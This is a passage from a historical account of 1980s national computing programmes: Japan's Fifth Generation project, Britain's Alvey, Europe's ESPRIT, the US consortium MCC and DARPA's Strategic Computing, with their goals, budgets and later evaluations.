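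Other accounts report early plans as if they were spending. *Japan's Billion Dollar Bet on AI*, a popular retelling, says MITI announced a programme worth "hundreds of billions of yen" in 1981. The ministry won its money one year at a time, so nobody could have known the final total then, and it came to a small fraction of that figure. Some totals may also include the follow-on project of 1993 to 1995, which added 2.6 billion yen according to Uchida's table and 2.8 billion according to Ueda's.

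### Why the computer makers did not take it up

Near the end of the project, MITI set up a high-level committee to judge the results. It rated them highly as research but concluded that they were still too far from what the market needed for companies to turn them into products within a few years.

Hardware was one reason. ICOT had designed special processors because it assumed that ordinary ones would handle logic badly. In the follow-on project, its programmers wrote KLIC, which translated KL1 into C, a language that almost any computer can run. One processor in a DEC workstation then ran KL1 at 3.7 million LIPS. The PIM/m's total of 200 million LIPS came to about 0.8 million per processor, so the commercial processor was nearly five times faster. About 55 such workstations would have matched the PIM/m's total, though the comparison favours the workstation a little because the single-processor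 version of KLIC did not have to coordinate with other processors. Makers of general-purpose chips could spread the cost of each new design over a huge number of buyers, while ICOT's chips served only one project.

Software was the second reason. In August 1992 ICOT gave away 77 programs over the internet, but many ran only on a PIM, which hardly anyone outside the project had. The language was also unfamiliar. MITI had made a similar mistake before. According to Cusumano, an earlier MITI-backed project wrote its programming tools for PL/I, a language that seemed neutral between existing camps, but PL/I never became popular, so few people could use the tools. KLIC came late but helped. By the end of 1994 people in 45 countries had copied ICOT's software, and dozens of universities were teaching parallel programming with KLIC.

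The applications also depended on knowledge that people wrote by hand. Helic-II, one of the best known, took the facts of a criminal case and predicted the possible judgments from the penal code and past cases. Uchida calls it very successful as a demonstration. To go further, it needed many more rules and cases, which only legal specialists could provide, and working with them proved harder than working with biologists. Quixote, ICOT's language for such knowledge, could describe complicated legal rules and chemical reactions, but its first version was slow and unstable because it did so much.

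None of this gave the machine a way to learn from large amounts of data. According to IPA, Japan's information technology promotion agency, research on machine learning and data mining grew from the late 1980s as a way round the limits of hand-written knowledge. ICOT did a little of this research. It studied induction, the inference of general rules from cases, and the follow-on project got interesting results on protein structure from a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that estimates probabilities from examples. But the main plan assumed that faster machines would make knowledge processing work, and with hand-written rules they mostly did not.

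If MITI had bet on machine learning instead, its ten-year project might still have ended in 1992 with good papers and no products. In 1982 there was little digital text to learn from, and computers were far too slow for anything like today's models. A stronger criticism is that ICOT kept building special hardware while workstations, which MITI's own committee had considered as a possible subject, were improving quickly.

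### Did it fail?

Many of the people who wrote evaluations for ICOT around 1992 had worked with it, and several did research on logic programming, so their praise of the field's progress is somewhat less reliable and their criticisms deserve more weight.

In *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project*, Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, which ran joint projects with ICOT, concludes that a whole computing system can be built on logic programming and made useful. He also concludes that special hardware gives such programs no advantage over general-purpose machines, and that the systems are not so much easier to use that people will switch. He saw confusion about whether the project was basic research or product development, which he blamed largely on differences between Western and Japanese views of research, and wrote that the United States was judging it as both. The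 distinction matters because several of ICOT's clearest results were negative answers, which are useful in research but a loss in product development.

David Warren of the University of Bristol saw a related problem in how ICOT worked. His *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* argues that a fixed length, fixed phases and promised hardware suited an industrial development project but made it hard to change direction. ICOT's *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, by contrast, explains that researchers planned each stage in detail only at the end of the one before, and that the budget depended on what they had achieved. Both accounts fit parts of the record. ICOT made a large change in 1985, when it replaced Prolog with GHC at the heart of its plans. But it kept the same final deliverable, a big parallel machine built for logic, from 1981 to 1992, even though by the end this was the part that needed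 reconsidering.

Edward Feigenbaum, whose 1983 book had warned Americans that the project threatened their lead, assessed its results ten years later in Feigenbaum and Shrobe (1993), *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project*. They found that ICOT had reached its planned speeds and had made KL1 an excellent system for logic programming on parallel machines, but that the applications were only demonstrations that nobody used in daily work. They concluded that the lack of useful applications and the choice of a language outside the mainstream had disenchanted the Japanese computer makers. Feigenbaum had built his career on applied expert systems, so he was likely to care more than most about the lack of useful applications. The complaint is still serious, because the project's purpose was knowledge processing and the applications were the evidence of whether it had succeeded.

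Garvey thinks that market success was the wrong standard, since the project had never planned commercial products. He describes it as the first large national AI project free from both military influence and the profit motive, and as open to foreigners. When the economic threat that American experts had predicted did not appear, people remembered the project as a failure. Garvey connects this to a worldwide change from research that states paid for as a public good to research that private firms ran for profit. By the time the project ended, market success seemed the natural test even for non-commercial research.

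Good evidence supports part of Garvey's argument. Fuchi dismissed short-term spin-offs in 1984, too early to be making excuses for the project's results. Bibel (1992) wrote in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* that the project would count as "a total failure" if judged by its immediate economic effect, but that this is a poor test of basic research, which may take many years to produce benefits. Garvey's argument doesn't explain the disappointment inside Japan, however. MITI's own committee asked about the market, and the disenchanted firms were the Japanese members that had lent ICOT its staff. They had not learned this commercial standard from American critics. More likely, the firms and ICOT's researchers wanted different things from the start, and MITI never made them choose.

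Odagiri and colleagues (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, assessed the consortium against the usual reasons for joint research. One reason is that companies bring different skills to a common problem, but Odagiri and colleagues judged that this may have mattered less at ICOT than in earlier Japanese consortia such as the VLSI Project. ICOT did well at gathering people from firms that would never have let them move permanently, and above all at spreading the knowledge they created. But the paper doubted that ICOT could be a model for other projects. Borrowing staff is most useful where good researchers cannot simply change jobs, so a country where they move freely gains much less from copying it.

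The project's most solid result may be its researchers. Around 30 of them moved to major universities between 1991 and 1993, and many earned doctorates for their work on the project. Warren thought that Japanese computer scientists were far better connected to the rest of the world than they had been in 1981. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, instead calls the plan the most valuable part, because drawing it up brought together Japan's leading experts and the best information from abroad, and industry received the result.

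Looking back after 25 years, Ueda argues that the project can't be given a single verdict, because its academic, economic, social and human results have no common unit. His list of ICOT's results is mostly academic. It includes a family of languages for solving problems with constraints, and ideas that reappeared in X10, an IBM language for very large parallel computers. Ian Foster, an American specialist in large-scale computing, wrote to Ueda that his own group's language, Swift, was really a form of concurrent logic programming. These influences are real, but they reached specialists more than the public, and Ueda is describing the descendants of his own work. He also argues that even 25 years is too short to judge the project's concepts. That may be right for programming languages, but not for the special hardware, which had lost to ordinary workstations before the follow-on project ended.

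Ueda's other point is harder to answer, because nobody knows what the same money would have done elsewhere. MITI's earlier spending offers one rough comparison. From 1971 to 1980 the ministry spent about 22 billion yen on pattern recognition, including recognition of the Chinese characters used in written Japanese. Cusumano reports that Toshiba and Fujitsu turned some of that work into products, among them machines that read addresses for the post office. The money went further at 1970s prices, but the main advantage was probably that companies were already working on the problem and knew how they would use the results.

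## How did Britain, Europe and American firms respond to Japan?

MITI presented the Fifth Generation plan to foreign governments at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981. Within three years a group of American firms, the British government and the European Community had all started large programmes of shared research. Supporters cited Japan to justify these programmes, but events before the conference had also done much to shape the British and European plans.

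### What the visitors heard in Tokyo

Britain sent six people, three of them professors, to hear Japan's plan for computers that would understand speech, reason, and explain their conclusions. Fourteen other countries also sent observers. *Policy-Making in Information Technology* (Keliher, 1987) reports that the British team came home sure that the Japanese were serious about changing how computers work. Japan's success in cars and chips made this easy to believe.

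The Japanese organisers wanted foreign academics to join the project but had not invited foreign companies, and many in Britain suspected that Japan wanted to take their ideas. Donald Michie, whose Edinburgh laboratory had been at the centre of the Lighthill dispute, compared working with Japan to "cooperating with a vacuum cleaner". *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology* (Ray, 1993) quotes the remark and cites a count of about 20 national programmes that followed the Japanese announcement.

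The American government took longer to decide. In January 1983 a committee on supercomputers convened by the White House science office met and could not agree. The Intelligence Community Staff's *Supercomputers* (1983), an official's account of the meeting for the intelligence agencies, reported no strong commitment to a concentrated response to Japan. DARPA launched Strategic Computing later that year.

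### The case for alarm and a sceptic's reply

Feigenbaum and McCorduck's 1983 book, *The Fifth Generation*, made the case for alarm to the general public. *The fifth generation* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984), an article drawn from the book, argued that knowledge would replace land, labour and capital as the main source of a nation's wealth. Machines that could reason would make professionals far more productive, and the knowledge used to design every other product would improve those products too. In their view, Japan had seen this first. It planned to spend $450 million of "seed money", which its companies would at least match. Even partial success would put Japan far ahead in the information business, and full success might give it an "unequivocal advantage" by the mid-1990s.

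*The Fifth Generation* argued that the United States was still two or three years ahead but was losing its lead "at the rate of one day per day", a line quoted in *The great race*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of the book. It offered Americans five choices: muddle through, form industrial consortia, join forces with the Japanese, concentrate on software, or set up a national laboratory for knowledge technology. It strongly favoured the laboratory.

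In 1983 John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who created LISP, wrote a sceptical *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*, which the magazine *Reason* published the next spring (McCarthy, 1984). He expected ICOT to succeed in building parallel machines for logic programming, which he considered straightforward engineering. He doubted that it would reach its larger goal, because common-sense reasoning needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited ICOT and asked who was working on common-sense reasoning, the answer was "no-one". He also doubted that engineers on three-year loans were suited to such work.

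McCarthy also disagreed about the remedy. In his draft for Reason (1983) he warned against anything like the Apollo moon programme, whose managers knew from the start what work was needed and could cut everything else. He thought such a programme would be disastrous in a field where nobody knew which research would matter. He wanted the government to let researchers propose their own goals and then choose the best proposals. This approach resembled DARPA's funding of AI in the 1960s and would have suited researchers like him, but his forecast held up well. ICOT's machines reached their planned speed range, while the applications that depended on knowledge remained demonstrations.

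McCarthy wrote that Western computer scientists had used Japan's Fifth Generation project to spur on their colleagues and governments. Gaines, himself a computer scientist, thought in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* that many in the industry clearly welcomed the prestige and funding that came with it. AI had been out of favour since the 1970s, and Japan had now made it the centre of a national plan.

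### American firms pool their research

William Norris, the head of the computer maker Control Data, led the private response in the United States. According to the Multinational Monitor (1984), his proposal to bar Japanese graduate students from American universities failed. But ten computer and chip firms, among them Motorola, Digital Equipment and Advanced Micro Devices, took up his idea for a joint research company. In 1982 they founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) and put Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency, in charge.

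Each founder paid a one-time fee of $500,000 for its shares, according to Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete*, and members paid separately for the research programmes they chose. The programmes covered chip design, chip packaging, software, and advanced computers, including AI. The founders expected to spend $50 million to $100 million a year, and around 1990 the budget was about $55 million, nearly all of it private.

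American antitrust law made such a venture risky because competitors who cooperate can be sued for restraining trade, and a plaintiff who wins can normally collect three times its losses. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduced this risk by requiring courts to weigh a joint research venture's benefits against its harm to competition before ruling it illegal, and by limiting plaintiffs to their actual losses if the firms had notified the government of the venture. MCC already existed, and Ray credits early private consortia like it with helping to win the change. More than 200 consortia followed in various industries, according to the IC² Institute's *R&D Collaboration on Trial*. Some would probably have formed without the law, although many people assume it encouraged them.

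MCC had a harder time. It planned its research in projects of six to ten years, and members grew impatient for something to sell. In January 1987 Lockheed became the third company in a week to say it would leave, after Unisys and Allied-Signal (Los Angeles Times, *Lockheed said it is leaving a high-tech consortium*, 1987). MCC had also hired many of its researchers from outside the member firms. The National Academies' *The Government Role in Civilian Technology* (1992) suggests that this slowed the transfer of results, because few people went back to a member company with what they had learned. At ICOT nearly all the researchers were on loan, but its members still did not take up the technology, which shows that loaned staff can carry results home only to employers who want to use them.

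MCC's managers moved towards shorter projects and new subjects such as telecommunications. Ray sees this as more flexible than ICOT ever was, and it kept MCC alive. But MCC then did less of the long-term research that American firms had created it to do.

### Britain turns a budget cut into a programme

Britain's response began with a dispute over research funding. In September 1981, a month before the Tokyo conference, a board of the Science and Engineering Research Council planned to cut microelectronics research by 25 per cent over five years. Laurence Clarke of the electronics company GEC, who chaired one of the council's committees, and David Thomas of its Rutherford Appleton Laboratory wanted to stop the cut. They decided their best chance was to propose a national programme so large that it would need new money.

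The Tokyo conference gave Clarke's group a reason to act. In January 1982 the group and the travellers returning from Tokyo spent four days near Oxford drawing up a £250 million plan with AI at its centre. Later that month they presented it to the heads of Britain's computer and electronics companies, who asked for a committee of inquiry. John Alvey of British Telecom chaired the committee, and its members included people from GEC and Plessey, the country's main chip makers. By the time it reported, AI was one of four subjects, alongside chips, software engineering and how people interact with machines, and the cost had risen to £350 million. The industrialist who prepared the section on chips told Keliher that he had written it by editing a draft of the European programme.

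The government accepted the plan in April 1983. Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament, sets out the terms:

- Public money would cover about £200 million of the £350 million over five years, and companies would pay the rest.
- The government would pay all the costs of university research but only half of a company's. The committee had wanted 90 per cent for some projects, but ministers thought that a firm paying a tenth would not care enough about the result.
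- Firms had to share know-how with their project partners and license results to others in the programme on reasonable conditions.
- The departments would find the money within their existing budgets.

An opposition peer asked how much Japan was spending. The minister, Lord Trefgarne, had no reliable figures beyond those in the Alvey report but was sure the amount was "fairly substantial".

Eventually 115 firms took part in 198 projects. Keliher, who finished his study while the programme was still running, concluded that the largest firms had steered it towards defence and telecommunications, where they already sold to the state. A spokesman for a software company told him that the chip work was "the electronics mafia ripping off the public purse". Software companies competed with chip makers for the same funds, so this is partly a rival's complaint, but chip makers did sit on the committee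 that decided how much funding chip work would get.

The official evaluation, published in 1991, found good research results but poor commercial ones, according to Ray, who worked on it. Projects met many of their technical targets. Companies and universities that had rarely worked together formed lasting networks, and the number of trained researchers grew. But British firms lost market share during the programme, and foreign companies bought all or part of several major ones.

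Alvey's evaluators gave several reasons why its results did not become products. Some companies had weak links between their laboratories and their factories. Partners spent months negotiating who would own the results, and no money arrived until everyone had signed. Projects then could not easily change direction when the market did, because every partner and the government had to agree. If a firm lost interest and withdrew, the others were stuck. Collaboration helped Alvey build networks but slowed product development.

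Brian Oakley, who directed Alvey from 1983 to 1987, conceded in the abstract of a later paper, *Look Back in Alvey*, that few successful products had come of it, and argued that research money cannot build an industry on its own. He blamed Britain's high interest rates, which discouraged companies from investing in new products. A director has an obvious reason to blame the economy, but the evaluators also wanted more investors who were willing to wait for a return. None of this shows how the firms would have done without Alvey, and they might have lost market share even faster. Still, ministers had promised that the programme would help British firms sell against foreign competitors, so sales are a fair test of that promise.

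### Did Tokyo change European research?

Philip Treleaven, a computer scientist at University College London, told ICOT's evaluators in 1992 that the project's main effect abroad had been on how governments organised research. He said that before the Tokyo conference, European companies and universities had very little contact even within one country, and almost none across borders. Afterwards, it became standard for publicly funded projects to be shared research that stopped short of products. He said his own department now worked more closely with Philips, Siemens and Thomson than with any British company.

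He also wrote, wrongly, that the European Commission set up ESPRIT in response to the conference. Keliher traces the programme to 1979, when Étienne Davignon, the European commissioner for industry, began worrying that European firms were falling behind American and Japanese ones. Davignon gathered twelve European firms: GEC, Plessey and ICL from Britain, Bull, Thomson and CGE from France, Siemens, AEG and Nixdorf from West Germany, Olivetti and STET from Italy, and Philips from the Netherlands. Consultants were at work by the end of 1980. The firms' final proposal reached the Community's governments in May 1982, seven months after the conference, so the alarm may well have made the proposal easier to approve.

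ESPRIT started in 1984 and covered microelectronics, software, office systems, factory automation and advanced information processing. The Community usually paid half a project's cost, and firms from at least two member states had to take part. The firms gained mostly in basic know-how and became more ambitious in their research, according to an OECD review that Ray cites. But ESPRIT had no formal way of connecting projects to what customers wanted, and distance and language made cooperation slower than in Alvey.

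Three of the twelve firms, ICL, Bull and Siemens, also set up a simpler venture in 1984, a research centre in Munich funded without government money. It had about 50 researchers, took on modest projects that its owners needed, and changed its research topics as circumstances changed.

Treleaven had reasons to be generous in crediting Japan. He had worked at ICOT, he advised the European Commission, and his department benefited from the new system. The evaluation of Alvey supports his claim that British habits changed, but much of the credit belongs to Davignon and to people like Clarke, who wanted shared programmes before they heard Japan's plan.

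### What foreigners expected and what Japan had

The January 1983 memorandum to the American intelligence agencies came with a list of Japan's ten-year targets, copied from the computer press. The table compares some of those targets, and the sum given in Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book, with what existed when the project ended.

| | Expected in the early 1980s | In 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of reasoning | 100 million to 1 billion LIPS | 150 to 200 million LIPS |
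| Translation | 100,000-word vocabulary, 90 per cent accurate | No system in daily use |
| Expert systems | 10,000 or more rules, consulted in ordinary speech | Demonstrations |
| Money | $450 million from the state, at least as much from firms | 54 billion yen from the state, no matching money from firms |

The $450 million the book had announced was about 112 billion yen at the 1982 exchange rate, and the state spent roughly half of that. The project cost about a quarter of the planned total, which included the firms' expected share.

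British planners overestimated Japan's spending by more. According to Keliher, they expected the Fifth Generation project to cost about £700 million. MITI's 54 billion yen over eleven years comes to about £240 million, even at the 1992 average rate of some 225 yen to the pound. Britain's response, the Alvey programme, was larger, with a planned cost of £350 million over five years. These figures slightly overstate the difference, since Alvey also covered chips, which Japan funded separately.

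Many well-informed people badly misjudged Japan's project because they treated a list of hopes as a schedule. The machine's speed was an engineering target, and ICOT met it. Accurate translation and conversation were listed with the same date, but they depended on new discoveries, as McCarthy had pointed out.

Much of the press also treated two Japanese projects as one. MITI was separately funding six companies to build, over eight years, a very fast computer for scientific calculation that would rival American supercomputers. That project was a direct commercial threat to an existing American industry. Gaines complained that journalists called both machines the fifth generation, which gave the reasoning computer the credibility of a much more conventional one. Even the intelligence memorandum included a question about a "fifth generation supercomputer".

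Foreigners' most natural mistake was to judge Japan's prospects by MITI's record. MITI's successful computer projects had followed IBM, but nobody had yet built a reasoning computer for Japanese firms to copy. Ray argues that foreigners also greatly overestimated how well the Japanese worked together. Firms in MITI's projects usually divided the work and kept valuable knowledge to themselves. MITI also misjudged software badly in SIGMA, a project to automate programming that it ran from 1985 with 194 companies and a budget of 25 billion yen. Sales of the resulting tools were negligible.

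Some of the evidence was in Feigenbaum and McCorduck's own account of visiting ICOT in August 1982, where they found forty researchers at long tables, with two Apple computers and a few terminals. They also reported that some firms had lent staff only under pressure from MITI and expected the project to become an international embarrassment. Feigenbaum and McCorduck treated this as a morale problem that a remarkable director would overcome. NEC was formally a keen member of ICOT, but a Japanese business magazine cited by Ray reported that in 1992 the company left its logo off the equipment it exhibited so that the public would not connect it with the project.

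The general fear of Japanese competition had better grounds. Japanese firms were taking the memory-chip market from American ones, which is why the US government helped to pay for SEMATECH in 1987. But it was a mistake to assume that Japanese firms would go on to do the same in AI.

### Can a false alarm pay for useful things?

Supporters of these programmes can reply that the alarm did good even though it was mistaken and ICOT never produced a thinking machine. In their view, governments would not have paid to connect Europe's fragmented computing research without a scare. Alvey trained people and built networks, and ESPRIT did the same across borders.

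The evidence supports this for skills and cooperation. It is weaker on how much extra money the alarm raised, at least in Britain, where the departments had to find their share within existing budgets. Some of that share must have come from other research or support for industry, and nobody has shown that the spending it replaced would have been less useful.

Alarm about Japan also influenced what the money was for. Because Alvey's supporters had presented it as an answer to Japanese competition, the evaluators had to judge it by competitiveness, which shared research was badly suited to improve. McCarthy described another harm in 1983, writing that the hope of quick applications was already drawing too many students in America and Britain away from basic research.

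Money raised this way can also be hard to keep. Alvey's planners meant it to be the first half of a ten-year effort, but the government funded five years and then replaced it with a much smaller national programme. British researchers increasingly looked to the European Community for support.

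## What did the US Strategic Computing programme achieve?

DARPA published its plan for Strategic Computing in October 1983 and spent $1 billion on the programme over ten years, on top of its normal computing budget. Its managers wanted machine intelligence, meaning computers that could see, understand speech and reason well enough to scout a battlefield or advise a fighter pilot. The programme never achieved that, but it produced a planning system that the Navy used in the Pacific, much better speech recognition, and parallel computers that set speed records. By 1990 DARPA was replacing the original goal with faster scientific computing, without announcing the change.

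### A pyramid and a timetable

Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, wrote the first proposal in September 1982. He drew the programme as a pyramid. In its final form, the base was shared facilities such as networks and research computers. Above it came better chips, then parallel computers built from those chips, then AI software for vision, speech, ordinary written language and expert systems. Advances in each layer were meant to make the next one possible, with military uses at the top. Kahn did not want to say in advance what those uses would be. He liked to compare research to the expedition of Lewis and Clark, who could not have described the American West before they crossed it.

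Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, had run a NASA space centre and wanted products with dates. When he tried the idea on members of Congress and their aides, they liked it but told him that a request for several hundred million new dollars needed a clear, hard-hitting case. In September 1983, while Kahn was in hospital, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist newly arrived from Xerox, rewrite the plan around three applications:

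- The Autonomous Land Vehicle, for the Army, would scout 50 kilometres across country without a driver, at up to 60 kilometres an hour.
- The Pilot's Associate, for the Air Force, would monitor the aircraft, help with navigation and tactics, and take spoken commands.
- Battle management, for the Navy, would draw conclusions about enemy forces, propose strikes and explain its reasoning.

Kahn found the new version "punchy" and "inflammatory", and agreed to supply its milestones only if it named no author.

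Kahn expected research to push applications into existence, while Cooper expected applications to pull research along. Either approach can work, but they lead to opposite decisions on everyday questions, such as whether to keep funding a promising result that no application needs. The two approaches also conflicted over timing. The vehicle needed an expert system that could apply 7,000 rules a second, when existing ones managed 50 to 100, and its designers had to start work years before anyone could deliver that. They could wait for a breakthrough or build with what was already on sale, in which case the research beneath them in the pyramid contributed nothing. Roland and Shiman found that the plan had no method for passing results from one layer to the next.

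According to *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury, 2020), Congress had made the money conditional on concrete objectives and milestones. Roland and Shiman think fear of Japan did more to persuade Congress to fund the programme. In April 1983, one House committee aide told Cooper to spend substantially more than the $50 million he was requesting for the first year. Cooper may therefore have promised more than he had to.

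Some experts objected at the time. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work on IBM's most important computer of the 1960s, sat on a Defense Department panel that endorsed the programme, but he dissented on AI. He feared that it would end up "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not ready to be solved.

### A vehicle built for demonstrations

Clinton Kelly, the DARPA manager who shaped the three applications, asked computer vision experts what the vehicle could achieve and by when. He thought their answers too cautious and, by his own account, added about 20 per cent. The Good Science Project, a group concerned with how governments fund research, has a detailed history of the vehicle.

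The aerospace company Martin Marietta won the contract, worth $10.6 million over 42 months. Its vehicle carried a colour video camera on the roof. One program found the edges of the road in each picture and calculated a centre line to follow. The computers were so slow that the vehicle often reached the end of the stretch they had analysed, and a second program then steered it along a path estimated from earlier pictures. In May 1985 the vehicle followed about 1,000 metres of road in about 1,000 seconds, which is slower than walking. That November, using a laser scanner to measure distances, it reached 10 kilometres an hour, and in 1986 it reached 20 on a longer course with some obstacles. In the summer of 1987 it drove across open country, around bushes, gullies and rocks, on a route its software had planned.

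The vehicle passed its tests, but preparing for them took up most of Martin Marietta's effort, sometimes for six months at a time. A change in the light or a new shadow could disrupt the vision software from one day to the next. One obstacle-avoidance program worked on the demonstration road but failed in a car park. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon told a review in November 1987 that the work was "too much demo-driven", and that the company was looking for existing techniques and neglecting the new research. Kanade's university was building a rival vehicle, but the program's failure in the car park supports his criticism. The Army had never asked for a driverless scout and showed little interest. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, after a first phase that cost more than $13 million.

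Carnegie Mellon built the rival vehicle, NavLab. Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's AI research, had suspected that a contractor with deadlines would avoid untried ideas, and he wanted to see "what a university could do with a lot less money." DARPA set aside $1.2 million for the first two NavLabs. The researchers had no speed targets, so they could try slow but promising methods, and they were still working on them long after the Army's vehicle project had ended.

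### The pilot's assistant and the fleet planner

The Air Force, unlike the Army, wanted its application. In 1986 DARPA gave Lockheed $13.2 million and McDonnell $8.8 million to develop the Pilot's Associate, and both companies matched the money, hoping to win the contract for the next fighter. The design combined five expert systems, which dealt with the mission plan, the state of the aircraft, the surrounding situation, tactics, and communication with the pilot.

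Lockheed demonstrated its version in a simulated flight in March 1988. The software handled a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan, advised on evasive action and released flares. It needed 180 minutes of computing for 30 minutes of flight, which made it six times too slow to use. Nobody considered that a failure, since the engineers had not used the fastest machines available and expected much better ones by about 1990.

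Soon afterwards DARPA told the Air Force to turn the research into a product for an existing aircraft, using computers already on the market. A presidential commission had urged the agency to develop more things that the services could use. Carl Lizza, who managed the project for the Air Force, regretted losing the freedom to "explore, create, postulate, and fail." The software itself was also flawed, with expert systems that sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice and could not reliably recognise certain manoeuvres. After the last demonstration, in June 1992, the official verdict was "unqualified success", but Lizza thought the cockpit displays were "anything but intelligent or intuitive". The Air Force had no such system in service by the end of the decade. Roland and Shiman mostly blame the change of orders. But in 1991 Lizza and a colleague listed gaps in basic knowledge, including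 how to reason with uncertain information, and a few more years of freedom might not have closed them.

The Navy's project went much better. Its developers installed their computers at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor, in a room that received the same data as the operations staff. Officers tried each version, and the developers corrected it. The first expert system tracked which ships were ready for duty and helped to assign them. By 1987 it did in 90 minutes what had taken the staff 15 hours, and the Navy was using it routinely. A related system went to sea on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* in 1986. Its main developers, at Carnegie Mellon, had no security clearance, so they had to test it on invented data and send the Navy a new version twice a year.

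This task suited hand-written rules because staff officers already knew how to do it, most of the facts came in as data, and a person could check the answer before any ship moved. It also did not need the new layers of the pyramid. Budget cuts kept the battle management teams from getting the parallel computers they had expected, and the system worked without them.

### Shells, speech, fast computers and chips

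Most of the money went to the research that Kahn cared about. One part of it, a general expert-system shell, was meant to support all three applications. A shell is an expert system without the specialist's rules, so programmers can add rules about medicine, ships or aircraft and use the same reasoning procedure for each. DARPA wanted one that could plan, handle uncertainty and explain its conclusions on any subject. It gave first contracts of $1.8 million to Teknowledge and $1.3 million to IntelliCorp, two young Californian companies. Edward Feigenbaum had helped to start Teknowledge and sat on IntelliCorp's board. Both companies produced better tools, but neither could make all these abilities work together in one program. Expert systems built for a single job continued to do well.

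Speech recognition made steady progress. In 1987 a Carnegie Mellon system recognised 1,000 words from any speaker with 95 per cent accuracy, but took ten times as long as the speech. By late 1989 its successor ran in nearly real time with 94 per cent accuracy. Charles Wayne, who took over the speech programme in 1988, gave every research group the same recorded samples and compared the results at annual meetings. This prevented the kind of dispute over testing that followed Harpy in 1976. Roland and Shiman conclude that the speech work met or exceeded its 1983 goals. That seems generous, because those goals included recognising 10,000 words in an office and 500 in a very noisy place such as a cockpit. Roland and Shiman themselves report that in 1990 researchers were still aiming for 5,000 words in real time by 1993, and that the systems still failed in noisy conditions.

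The programme's most visible results were in parallel computing. Stephen Squires, who managed this work, gave small sums to many designs and larger sums to those that still worked when scaled up. The best known was the Connection Machine, built by a new company, Thinking Machines, with up to 65,536 simple processors that all carried out the same instruction on different pieces of data. By 1988 its second version could sustain between 2 and 10 billion calculations a second on large problems. In May 1991 a machine that Intel developed with DARPA funding set a record of 8.6 billion calculations a second.

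Unlike ICOT, Squires turned his machines towards ordinary numerical work once he saw how well they did it. This brought in more users, though many had government connections. *Computer technology*, a 2003 review of Roland and Shiman's book in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that 90 per cent of Thinking Machines' computers went to federal agencies or defence contractors. The machines were very hard to program. In 1993 congressional auditors criticised DARPA for focusing too much on hardware while the software remained "too primitive", and for buying almost entirely from Intel and Thinking Machines. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy the following year.

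Some of the most useful spending was on shared facilities. Conway and Carver Mead, of the California Institute of Technology, had simplified the rules of chip design so that people outside chip companies could design a chip and send the design to a factory as an electronic file. Kahn used their method to set up MOSIS, a service at the University of Southern California that had chips made for researchers and put many designs on one silicon wafer to share the cost. Students could get a chip of their own design within weeks. MOSIS began in 1979, before Strategic Computing, which only helped to expand it. DARPA went on paying for the service because nobody could turn it into a profitable business.

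DARPA also estimated in 1988 that the programme had helped 120 students earn master's degrees in computer science and 100 earn doctorates.

### Why the money fell short

Roland and Shiman's figures show how far the budget fell behind the plan.

| Fiscal year | Planned in 1983 | Available |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $95 million | $68 million |
| 1986 | $150 million | $104 million |
| 1987 | $150 million | $102 million |
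| 1988 | $150 million | $132 million |

Over these four years the programme received about three-quarters of the planned money. The shortfall in 1985 was mostly because DARPA transferred some of its work, including research on radiation-resistant chips, to the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence programme President Reagan had started.

In December 1985 Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which required automatic spending cuts to balance the federal budget by 1990. The Defense Department had to make half of the first $11.7 billion in cuts. Reagan exempted military pay and missile defence, so the rest of the department's budget was cut more. The $104 million for 1986 also excludes $12 million that Congress had reserved for a computing centre at Syracuse University.

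The programme's founders, Cooper, Kahn and Conway, all left DARPA in 1985, and the new leaders had other priorities, including anti-tank weapons and an aircraft that would fly to the edge of space. The aircraft alone cost $100 million in 1987, almost as much as all of Strategic Computing.

Managers shared out the losses differently. Carnegie Mellon got one new vehicle instead of five. Squires protected the machines he was building and cut nearly everything else in his area by 86 per cent, including software and programming tools. The auditors' later complaint about primitive software partly resulted from that choice. He also got $15 million from the missile defence programme in 1987 in return for help with its computers.

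### Jack Schwartz and the change of goal

Jack Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office in September 1987. He thought the agency was behaving like a swimmer struggling against the current towards a chosen destination. He argued that, with its small budget, it should wait for a good wave, like a surfer. He did not consider AI a good wave, because programs that worked on small problems broke down on large ones, and money could not supply the missing ideas.

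Schwartz cut spending on AI and robotics from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989, and planned to cut funding for expert systems from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million by 1990. When researchers at Carnegie Mellon showed him measurements of their progress in speech, language and driving, he replied that he "didn't see any new ideas." But he increased funding for speech, where the shared tests made progress visible, and paid for new work on machine learning and neural networks. Robert Simpson, one of his managers, disagreed with the cuts and listed more than 80 AI systems in use or at the prototype stage. Simpson's lobbying later won back much of the money for basic AI research.

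The failure of the general shell suggests that Schwartz was right about expert systems. Neural networks were also a good choice, though they took more than twenty years to transform the field. He had less reason to dismiss measured progress for lacking new ideas, because speech recognition improved mostly through steady refinement.

He favoured fast computing, and Squires pursued it, having set himself the target of a machine that could do a trillion operations a second. In 1991 Congress created a government-wide programme in high-performance computing, whose target problems included weather forecasting and drug design. These problems suited the parallel machines much better than AI did. The same year DARPA put AI software and computer hardware into separate offices, which ended the idea of a single pyramid.

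DARPA published no annual report on Strategic Computing after 1988, and its director did not mention the programme at the budget hearings of March 1990. The programme ended on 30 June 1993. Congress never asked what had become of machine intelligence. Roland and Shiman could not find an account of the programme's total cost, and Roland had to file a freedom-of-information request.

### Did the parts add up?

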